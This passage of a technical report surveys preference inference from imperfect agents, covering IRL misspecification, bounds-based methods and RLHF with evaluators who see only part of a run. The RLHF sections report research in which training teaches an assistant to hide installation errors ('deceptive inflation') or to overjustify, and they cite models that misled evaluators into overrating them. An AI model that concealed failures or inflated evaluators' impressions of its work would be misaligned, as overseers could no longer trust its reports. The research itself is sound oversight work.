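| Network that assumes perfect planning | 67% | 87% | 61% |
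| Network that assumes softmax noise | 80% | 74% | 60% |
| Learned, with some utilities known | 90% | 87% | 62% |
| Learned, starting from perfect planning | 86% | 89% | 64% |
| Learned from scratch | 3% | 3% | 72% |
| Exact planning calculation | 72% | 98% | 26% |

The network that learned from scratch predicted actions best, but its inferred utilities were almost worthless, as one would expect from the theorem when nothing constrains the planner to be rational. The exact calculation was the best at recovering the perfect planner's utilities but the worst at predicting its actions, partly because several actions are often equally good and the method can't determine which one the agent will take.

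Shah and colleagues conclude that the gain from learning a planner is smaller than the loss from replacing an exact calculation with a neural network. Their results support this for the six agents without noise, since the exact calculation scored at least 96% for five of them, including four with biases it didn't model. But it scored only 9% for two of the noisy agents, and the learned planners did better over all twelve agents. The assumption that a person plans the same way in every task is also stronger outside a set of mazes, since people may have different habits for different kinds of decision.

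### When mistakes help the observer

If the observer does know the planner, an imperfect planner can reveal more than a perfect one. Suppose an agent knows that the market is open and values the café at 4, and the observer wants to know whether the agent values the market at 5 or 10. An exact agent goes to the market every day in either case. A softmax agent with α = 1 goes on 73% of days if the market is worth 5 and 99.8% if it is worth 10, so the observer can eventually infer the value from how often the agent goes.

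Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) prove in *Human irrationality* that the difference can be as large as possible. In some problems with a single choice between two actions, the exact agent's policy reveals nothing about which of many utility functions it has, while the softmax agent's policy identifies the function completely.

They found a similar effect in a driving simulation with four possible utility functions. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whichever function they had. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead left the road to overtake if they valued speed enough. An observer who knew the planning horizon typically gave the correct function a probability of 50% for the three-step drivers, 44% for the five-step drivers and only 25%, no better than guessing, for the seven-step drivers.

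Chan and colleagues also simulated eight kinds of imperfect planning in small random environments by changing parts of the Bellman equation. One kind of agent overestimated its control over events, and another expected good outcomes too often. At some strength of the bias, every kind of agent except one that distorted gains and losses revealed more about its preferences than an exact planner did. The comparison used the best strength for each kind, so it shows that a bias can help inference, but it does not show that people's actual biases do. Many of the biases made inference harder when they were extreme.

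The benefit disappears if the observer has the wrong model. Suppose a woman plans only as far as the café and never considers the open market beyond it, which is equally likely to be worth 3 or 10 to her. She goes to the café either way, so an observer who knows how she plans keeps the probability of 10 at 50%. An observer who assumes a softmax agent with α = 1 that considers both places lowers it to 0.3%. If we penalise each observer by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the truth, the mistaken observer's average penalty is 2.8. An observer who ignored the walk would have a penalty of 0.7.

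Chan and colleagues also found in simulations that treating a biased agent as a softmax agent could leave the observer worse off than making no inference. The observer often did much better by assuming the right kind of bias, even at the wrong strength. Modelling a short planning horizon as a steep discount factor, or the other way round, also worked better than the softmax assumption. All the agents were simulated, so the study did not test the harder task of finding out which biases a real person has.

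### Good predictions with the wrong values

Observers can check their predictions against what people do, but they can't check inferred utilities in the same way. Steinhardt and Evans warn that an error in the model may therefore go unnoticed. In one of their examples, someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. An observer who thinks she enjoys boring tasks will predict her behavior correctly on 99 days out of 100.

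Suppose this observer assigns a 99% probability each day to her doing the boring task. The probability of the whole record is then 0.99⁹⁹ × 0.01, or 0.0037. A second observer knows her goal but slightly misunderstands the work it requires, and so expects her to take a day off 6% of the time. This observer predicts day 100 with 99% confidence, so the probability of the whole record is 0.94⁹⁹ × 0.99, or 0.0022. The record favours the first observer by a factor of 1.7, even though that observer is wrong about what she wants.

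If she goes through ten such periods, the factor grows to about 210, so more data of the same kind makes the wrong values look more certain. If the second observer had expected a day off 5% of the time instead of 6%, the evidence would have favoured the right values. The outcome depends on a small error in a detail unrelated to her values.

One reply is that the correct explanation should predict finer details, such as which tasks she does first. Steinhardt and Evans accept that this may happen but doubt that observers can count on it. For example, language models that treated text as a chain of words for a long time predicted it better than models built on grammar, although linguists had good reason to think sentences have a grammatical structure.

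The same problem arises with procrastination. Suppose Alice has nine days to finish a paper, and the work has a utility of −1. Steinhardt and Evans simulated an observer who infers how much she values having it done, assuming that she makes softmax choices without discounting. The observer reasons that she should start at once if she cares about the paper, since waiting only delays the reward. After Alice has waited six days, the observer is very confident that finishing is worth less to her than avoiding the work.

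Alice finishes on the last possible day. The observer can now explain her whole record only by assuming that her choices are very noisy, so it returns roughly to the estimate it had before watching her. An observer that allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes sure that she doesn't care. A longer deadline would widen the gap between the two observers' estimates, because Alice would wait on more days.

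Records of behaviour can also leave out the events that explain it. A website may log a student reading course notes every evening but not the exam she passes or the job she gets as a result. Many services hold only short records of many people, which makes it hard to tell whether two people have different goals or are at different stages of the same plan.

### Which modelling errors are harmless

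No model of a person is exactly right, so it matters which modelling errors are tolerable. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this for observers with unlimited data, using two standards. The weaker standard requires the inferred utilities to lead to the same best policies as the true ones, while the stricter requires them to rank all policies in the same order as the true ones do. The table shows what an observer who assumes the softmax rule with hard values can guarantee.

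| What the observer has wrong | Same best policies | Same ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| The noise level α | Yes | Yes |
| The form of the noise, if the agent takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Yes | No |
| The discount factor | No | No |
| The agent's transition function | No | No |

If α is the same in every situation, getting it wrong only rescales the inferred utilities. In the second row, Fred doesn't meet this condition, because he most often takes the action he would rather avoid. An observer who assumes perfect planning has no guarantee against error.

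The last row matters most when beliefs are uncertain, because the guarantee no longer holds if the observer is wrong about what the agent thinks its actions do, even if the observer is right about everything else.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two utility functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies alike, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated functions are about 0.5 apart. They prove that any error in the discount factor or transition function, however small, can produce a distance of at least 0.5, unless the agent's actions make no difference to what happens next. Two years earlier, they had expected small errors of this kind to do little damage.

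This can happen when large utilities nearly cancel. Suppose a deal gives an agent a utility of −9,000 now and 10,000 at the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the deal is worth nothing overall, so the agent is indifferent to it. An observer who knows about the 10,000 but assumes a discount factor of 0.91 will infer from this indifference that the immediate utility is −9,100. The deal's true and inferred values then differ by 100 under either discount factor, which could outweigh everything else the agent cares about.

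Small errors in the observed behaviour can be even worse. If a softmax agent chooses the market on 50.1% of days and the observer's sample gives 49.9%, the observer will infer the opposite preference. Skalse and Abate prove that for any planner whose policy changes smoothly with the utilities, an error in the policy, however small, can bring the distance between the inferred and true utilities arbitrarily close to 1.

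These results describe the worst case, so one bad pair of utility functions is enough to rule out a guarantee. The distance measure also ignores the strength of preferences, so reversing two options the agent values almost equally counts as a complete reversal. An observer with good reason to exclude huge offsetting utilities may be much safer than the theorems suggest, as long as the true utility function isn't excluded too. Still, the theorems show that an observer can't assume a small error in the model will cause only a small error in the inferred values.

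The longer article *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) brings this work together and relates it to other errors. Freedman and colleagues, for instance, found that being wrong about which options a person had can be catastrophic. If the road to the market was closed, a person's trip to the café isn't evidence about how much they like the market, but an observer who thinks the road was open will take it as evidence that they prefer the café.

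### Bounding mistakes instead of modelling them

An observer may be able to say how costly someone's mistakes are without knowing what causes them. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, build a method on such bounds. For each person k, the observer declares the most utility, εₖ, that the person could be losing. The method then keeps every utility function that is consistent with all the bounds:

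$$\Big\{\,U:\ \max_{\pi} J_U(\pi)-J_U(\pi_k)\le \varepsilon_k\ \text{ for every } k\,\Big\}$$

Here J_U(π) is the total expected utility of policy π under U. Suppose the market is open and the café is worth 4. One person goes to the café and loses at most 1 by not going to the market, so the market is worth at most 5. Another goes to the market and loses at most 0.5 by not going to the café, so the market is worth at least 3.5. Together, these choices show that the market is worth between 3.5 and 5, even if neither person chose well.

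Each additional person can shrink the set but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues prove that the set can shrink towards the functions that make the truly best policy optimal, even if nobody in the data comes close to that policy. This requires tight enough bounds and people whose behaviour covers enough of the problem. Poiani and colleagues had earlier shown that imperfect experts narrow the set, but their work also relied on having an optimal expert.

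In a test on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, each simulated person knew about one portal and moved as if the others didn't exist. The observer didn't have to model these beliefs. The researchers measured how far the truly best policy fell short when scored by the inferred utilities. As the number of people grew from 1 to 20, the shortfall dropped from 0.39 to 0.04. With a standard maximum-entropy method, which assumes noisy but unbiased choices, it dropped only from 0.56 to 0.55.

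They also trained a small language model on answers from five sources, each of which could use only one of five arithmetic tools correctly. The inferred scores favoured a correct answer over a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average. The maximum-entropy method's scores did so 32% of the time, worse than guessing, because the method rewarded mistakes that were common in the data.

The bounds replace the model of the planner that other methods use. If they are too loose, nearly every utility function remains, and if they are too tight, the observer may discard the true one. Kim and colleagues suggest adjusting unknown bounds by trial and error, but an observer can't tell from behaviour how much someone is losing without assuming something about what they want. The method also requires all the people to share one utility function. It can never exclude the function that values everything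 equally, so the researchers choose among the remaining functions by favouring those that separate the people from a policy known to be poor.

### When a system has beliefs and goals at all

All these methods assume that the agent is well described as having beliefs and goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of explaining a system the intentional stance, and saw it as an observer's choice. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) give a mathematical version in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They attribute to a system an imagined environment and an event that counts as success. The description fits if the system's behaviour maximises the probability that success happens at least once in that environment.

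Every system, even a thermostat, fits some description of this kind. For example, if a description makes success impossible, all behaviour is equally good under it. Any system that doesn't behave randomly also fits a description under which only its actual behaviour is optimal. The observer can suppose the system believes that it will lose all chance of success if it ever acts differently. Like the fixed list that explained Fred, this description fits perfectly but is no use. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't yet identify which descriptions are worth using.

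Their framework also shows that inferring beliefs from optimal behaviour can mislead. Suppose an agent needs to succeed only once. With probability 0.9 it succeeds at the first step without noticing and enters a place where action A would bring a second success. Otherwise it enters an identical-looking place where only action B brings success. The agent should choose B, because its choice matters only if it has failed so far. An observer who thinks the agent wants as many successes as possible will wrongly conclude that it believes the second place is more likely.

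A description of an agent becomes testable when choices of one kind constrain choices of another. If an agent values one outcome at 0 and another at 10, expected utility theory requires it to value an even chance of the two at 5. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested language models this way, using utilities fitted to the models' choices between pairs of outcomes. Larger models' valuations of lotteries came closer to the expected utility of the outcomes.

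A language model could have failed this test, so passing it is better evidence than a description that fits any behaviour. But a model that must pick one of two options will produce a ranking even if it has no stable preference, so the result is stronger evidence if the choices stay the same when the experimenter reorders the options, rewords them or allows the answer "neither". Even if the model answers questions about lotteries consistently, the same utilities may not predict what it does when it acts.

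## Learning from people who see only part of what they judge

An observer who is wrong about what an agent believes may also be wrong about what it values. Developers of AI systems run this risk when they train a system on people's judgements of its work. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called evaluators compare pairs of runs, such as two attempts at a task, and say which they prefer. A program called the learner fits a utility function to these comparisons, and the developers train the system to score highly on it. In this report's terms, the evaluator is the agent and the learner is the observer.

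Standard RLHF assumes that evaluators see everything the system did, which is often untrue. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an early case of a simulated robot hand that was meant to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched on video and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. Similarly, someone who gives a chatbot's answer a thumbs up may not have seen the web pages it drew on.

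### The belief matrix

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, apply the belief model to such an evaluator. They put the evaluator's beliefs in a matrix B, with a row for everything the evaluator might see and a column for everything that might have happened. The entry B(s | o) is the probability that the evaluator gives to the sequence of states s after seeing the observations o. These beliefs may come from Bayes' rule, but they don't have to. If G(s) is the total utility of a run to the evaluator, the run appears to be worth

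$$G_B(o)=\sum_s B(s\mid o)\,G(s)$$

and the evaluator chooses between two runs by applying the softmax rule to these apparent values.

In the paper's main example, an AI assistant installs software. Installing the graphics drivers is worth 1 to the evaluator, and installing a further package, CUDA, is worth another 10. A failed attempt to install CUDA subtracts 5, or 6 if the assistant hides the failure by suppressing error messages. The evaluator sees only a log. If the log shows only the driver installation, the assistant may have stopped there, or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed and hidden the error. Suppose the evaluator thinks these two possibilities are equally likely.

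| What the log shows | Stopped after the drivers | Failed, error hidden | Failed, error shown | Succeeded | Apparent utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Drivers, then an error | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −4 |
| Drivers and CUDA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| True utility of the run | 1 | −5 | −4 | 11 | |

A hidden failure is the worst outcome in the table, but the evaluator prefers its log to one that shows an open failure. A learner that assumes the evaluator sees everything therefore concludes that the evaluator prefers hidden failures to open ones. In general, if a given run always looks the same to the evaluator, this learner can use unlimited comparisons to recover the apparent utility of each run, up to an added constant.

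### Hiding failures and overexplaining

The system then learns whichever policy has the highest apparent utility. The next table compares three policies in two situations. In the first, CUDA installs successfully 50% of the time, and an evaluator who sees the drivers-only log thinks there is a 50% chance that a failure was hidden. In the second, CUDA installs successfully 10% of the time, and the evaluator thinks that chance is 90%.

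| Policy | True utility, 50% success | Apparent utility, 50% suspicion | True utility, 10% success | Apparent utility, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first situation, RLHF teaches the assistant to hide errors, and the evaluator overestimates its work by 1.5 on average. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. Their definition depends on what the evaluator ends up believing, so it doesn't require the assistant to intend anything. In the second situation, the best policy is to stop after the drivers, but a suspicious evaluator takes the short log as a sign of a hidden failure. So the assistant learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because a visible failure shows that it hid nothing. Lang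 and colleagues call this overjustification and compare it to a student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

More suspicion would solve the first problem, since the assistant no longer benefits from hiding errors once the evaluator's suspicion exceeds 5/6. But when the chance of success is below one in three, no level of suspicion makes standard RLHF choose the right policy, which is to stop after installing the drivers. Trying to install CUDA and hiding errors always looks better to the evaluator than stopping, because a failed attempt leaves the same log as stopping would and a successful one delights the evaluator.

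Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these two failures must occur whenever RLHF produces a policy that isn't truly the best and the best policy isn't among those that look best. A policy's apparent utility minus its true utility equals the evaluator's average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The RLHF policy has a higher apparent utility than the best policy and a lower true utility, so this difference is larger for the RLHF policy. Compared with the best policy, it must therefore have a larger average overestimate, which is deceptive inflation, or a smaller average underestimate at the expense of true utility, which is overjustification. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.

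The problem disappears if the evaluator knows the system's policy exactly and reasons perfectly about it, because the errors then average out. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic.

### What a learner can recover if it knows the beliefs

A learner that knows the belief matrix can look for a utility function that explains the evaluator's choices given what the evaluator believed. Even with unlimited comparisons, it can't distinguish the true G from any function of the form

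$$\tilde G(s)=G(s)+G'(s)+c,\qquad \sum_s B(s\mid o)\,G'(s)=0\ \text{ for every } o$$

where c is a constant and G′ is itself the total of some utilities assigned to states. The constant is harmless, but G′ can be dangerous. It raises the utility of some runs and lowers that of others that look the same, so the changes cancel in the evaluator's expectation.

The CUDA example has an ambiguity of this kind. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. Suppose an evaluator who sees a success thinks the two cases are equally likely. Both are really worth 11, but the evaluator would make the same choices if success were worth 21 with suppression and 1 without, since these values also average 11. A learner could model the evaluator's beliefs correctly and still settle on these values. It would then teach the assistant to hide its failures,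 because hiding errors would have an expected value of 8 and showing them −1.5.

In the paper's other example, the learner can recover everything. The assistant installs Python, worth 1, and may then try to install NumPy, worth 5 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. NumPy installs silently unless the assistant asks for a detailed log, which the evaluator values at −1. If the log mentions only Python, the assistant may have stopped there or NumPy may have installed silently. If the evaluator thinks silent success has a 10% chance, they will value this log at 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5.

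The learner can work out the value of stopping after installing Python from other runs that the evaluator sees clearly. Doing nothing is worth 0, an immediate NumPy error is worth −1, and a NumPy error after installing Python is worth 0. Replacing an error with a stop therefore adds 1, so stopping after installing Python is worth 1. Silent success must then be worth (1.5 − 0.9)/0.1 = 6, which is correct. This calculation assumes that utilities add up across states, so that an error is equally bad whether or not Python is already installed.

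The inference also depends heavily on the belief matrix. If the learner assumed that the evaluator gave silent success a 20% chance instead of 10%, it would infer a value of 3.5 instead of 6. If NumPy has an even chance of installing, assuming any figure above 12.5% would make the detailed log seem better than the silent installation, which is actually the best policy. Lang and colleagues prove that when no ambiguity remains, sufficiently small errors in the matrix cause only small errors in the inferred utilities. But an error of a few percentage points can be too large when the evaluator considers the true explanation unlikely, as in this example.

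They tested both kinds of learner on a simulated evaluator in four versions of these examples. Standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the learner that knew the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. One of those three successes was luck, because in theory the feedback still left the answer ambiguous. Both learners received the evaluator's exact choice probabilities for every pair of runs, so the tests don't show how many real comparisons the learners would need.

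### Modelling beliefs as features

The belief matrix has a column for every possible sequence of states, and nobody judges a long computer log by assigning probabilities to all of them. Lang and Forré instead assume that evaluators think in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or has a security hole. Each feature i has a value wᵢ to the evaluator, a true strength λᵢ(s) in the run, and a strength εᵢ(o) that the evaluator believes it has:

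$$G(s)=\sum_i w_i\,\lambda_i(s),\qquad \text{rating}(o)=\sum_i w_i\,\varepsilon_i(o)$$

The learner uses the ratings and the believed strengths to find the values, then applies those values to the true strengths. For simplicity, the main theory assumes that evaluators can give each run a numerical rating instead of only comparing pairs.

In one of their examples, an evaluator rates four blocks of code and misses a vulnerability in one of them. Suppose valid code is worth 4 to her and a vulnerability −10. She rates the vulnerable block 4, though it is really worth −6. Her ratings of the other three blocks show how she values validity, simplicity and syntax errors. A fifth block has the same true features as the one she misjudged, but this time she notices the vulnerability and rates the block −6. The table shows the value each learner would infer for a vulnerability.

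| Learner | Four blocks | Five blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes that she sees everything | 0 | −5 |
| Knows what she believes | Any value fits | −10 |

With four blocks, the learner that assumes she sees everything infers that she doesn't mind vulnerabilities. The learner that is given her beliefs finds no evidence in the ratings about whether she minds them. With the fifth block, the second learner infers her preference correctly, even though she still misjudges one of the blocks, while the first averages two contradictory ratings.

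The ambiguity disappears if the true features of every possible run can be written as a weighted sum of the features she believed she saw in the runs she rated. She must sometimes notice each kind of problem, but she doesn't have to notice it every time. The learner must also know which blocks really contain vulnerabilities, including the one she missed.

### When a different belief model is good enough

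In practice, developers don't know which features an evaluator uses. Lang and Forré therefore ask when a learner can use a belief model that differs from the evaluator's. They say one model covers another if, for any values the evaluator might have, the first can reproduce both the true utilities of the runs and the evaluator's ratings. If a model covers the evaluator's real one and leaves no ambiguity, any values in it that match the ratings give the correct utility for every run.

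For example, the evaluator may think only of "vulnerabilities", while the learner's model separates database attacks from memory errors. The learner's model covers hers if its two features always add up to her single feature, both for what is actually in the code and for what she believes is in it. But the finer model needs more evidence. If she has noticed only database attacks, the learner can't tell what she thinks of memory errors, even though she doesn't distinguish between the two. Assuming that both kinds have the same value would remove this ambiguity.

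Lang and Forré use a similar assumption in an example where an evaluator watches a hand press a button on a two-by-two grid. The evaluator sees the grid only from below and doesn't care about its orientation. A learner can recover the utilities if it assumes that orientation doesn't matter, but not if it allows each orientation to have a different value.

A covering model can differ from the evaluator's own, but it must reproduce the ratings exactly. Lang and Forré leave models that are slightly wrong to future work.

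They suggest building a covering model from a large AI model. Its internal activity when it reads the full run would supply the true features, and its activity when it reads only what the evaluator saw would supply the believed features. The learner would fit a weighted sum of the believed features to the ratings, then apply the same weights to the true features. If the evaluator misses something only because it was out of view, the same AI model can supply both sets of features. The method is then close to standard RLHF, except that the learner is given only the evaluator's view while it learns from the ratings.

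If the evaluator saw the vulnerable code but didn't understand it, the AI model's representation of her beliefs must also leave out the vulnerability. Lang and Forré suggest asking the model to think like a typical evaluator, training it further to do so, or using a less capable version from earlier in its training. They did not test the proposal, and they call this its most speculative part, because a model that imitates a person's answers may still represent internally what the person missed.

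### When the learner has to reconstruct the beliefs

A learner may also try to calculate the evaluator's beliefs from a record of observations and actions, using an estimated model of how the state changes and what signals it produces. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, bound how far errors in this estimated model can distort the inferred utilities. They assume the evaluator's choices follow the beliefs of a perfect Bayesian who knows the true model, so the analysis doesn't cover an evaluator who is too trusting or too suspicious.

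They also assume finitely many hidden states and observations, utilities that are weighted sums of known features, and a learner that knows the starting belief and the noise level. Their main result also requires that the transition and observation probabilities have a softmax form and that the estimates are already close to the truth.

A mistake in one belief update carries over into the next, so errors could grow over a long run. To rule this out, Zolnouri and Cayci require the world to forget its past quickly enough. Let κ_P be the smallest overlap between the distributions of the next state from any two current states, and κ_O the same for the distributions of observations. An overlap of 1 means that the two distributions are identical. If ε is the most error that a single update can add, then the expected error in the belief after t steps is at most

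$$\frac{1-c^{\,t}}{1-c}\,\epsilon,\qquad c=(1-\kappa_P)(4-3\kappa_O)<1$$

For instance, if κ_P is 0.7 and κ_O is 0.5, then c is 0.75. If each update adds at most 0.01, the expected error stays below 0.04 however long the run is.

Many ordinary problems don't meet this condition. In the lunch example, the market stays open or closed all day, so κ_P is zero, and the overlap between the two distributions of the light is 0.4. This gives c = 2.8, so the theorem doesn't apply. It also wouldn't apply to a failed installation that stays failed. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that the condition may be too strict for worlds that change slowly or almost predictably.

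The error in the inferred utilities then has two main parts. With N comparisons, d features and an average belief error of ε_b per run, and leaving out logarithmic factors, it is at most about

$$\frac{1}{\rho}\sqrt{\frac{d}{N}}+K\sqrt{\epsilon_b}$$

where ρ and K depend on the length of the runs and the size of the utilities. More comparisons shrink the first part but not the second. To halve the second part, the learner has to cut the belief error to about a quarter. The last step of the proof doesn't use the fact that the evaluator's beliefs are correct, so the same bound should hold for a mistaken evaluator if the learner could reconstruct her mistaken beliefs accurately.

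All three of their experiments are simulations. In the first, the belief error levelled off over 25 steps and grew roughly in proportion to the error in the estimated model, as the theorem predicts. In the second, a learner estimated the transition and observation functions from incomplete records. After 20 rounds, its error had fallen to about 42% of its initial value, although the researchers had selected five simulated worlds that met their conditions. The third tested how belief errors affect the inferred utilities, using between 10 and 50,000 comparisons. The error in the utilities fell as comparisons increased and was generally larger when the belief error was larger. This experiment added errors directly to the features instead of reconstructing beliefs, so none of the three tested the whole process from records to utilities.

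The experiments support the direction of these effects better than the size of the bound. At the smallest belief error in the third experiment, the full bound never falls below about 8, even with unlimited comparisons, although no estimate the program was allowed to return could have been wrong by more than about 4 in the same units. The bound also loosens quickly as runs get longer. With runs of 10 steps, 1/ρ is about 10, but with runs of 100 steps and the same utilities per step, it is nearly 500 million.

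### Tests with real evaluators

There is good evidence that real evaluators make the mistakes these models describe. Lang and Forré cite 2024 work by Wen and colleagues in which language models misled people with limited time or skill to judge answers and programs into overrating the models' performance. There is very little evidence on whether modelling evaluators' beliefs would correct this, because the tests described above all used simulated evaluators or none.

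Studies that learn utilities from real people's ratings can also be very small. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated recordings of simulated movement and often gave different ratings to recordings with similar task scores. The study didn't test partial views, but its result shows a difficulty for belief models, because different ratings may reflect different tastes or different beliefs about what happened.

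To test the belief model directly, experimenters would show people part of each run, ask what they think happened, and record which runs they prefer. They would then show the full runs and ask again which ones people prefer. If the model works, the first preferences and the stated beliefs together should predict the second preferences.

Even a successful test of this kind would not cover mistakes about the future. *RLHS* (2025) studies people who misjudge how an AI system's advice will turn out for them after the conversation ends, and distinguishes this from having a partial view. Someone could make this mistake even after reading all of the advice.

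Measuring beliefs is also harder outside an experiment. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) argues that methods for modelling evaluators' beliefs need either a known right answer or beliefs that researchers can measure, which limits their use in open-ended interactions. In the installation log example, an experimenter can ask the evaluator how likely a hidden error is. But after an assistant has spent a day changing a large program, the evaluator may not know which possibilities to consider.
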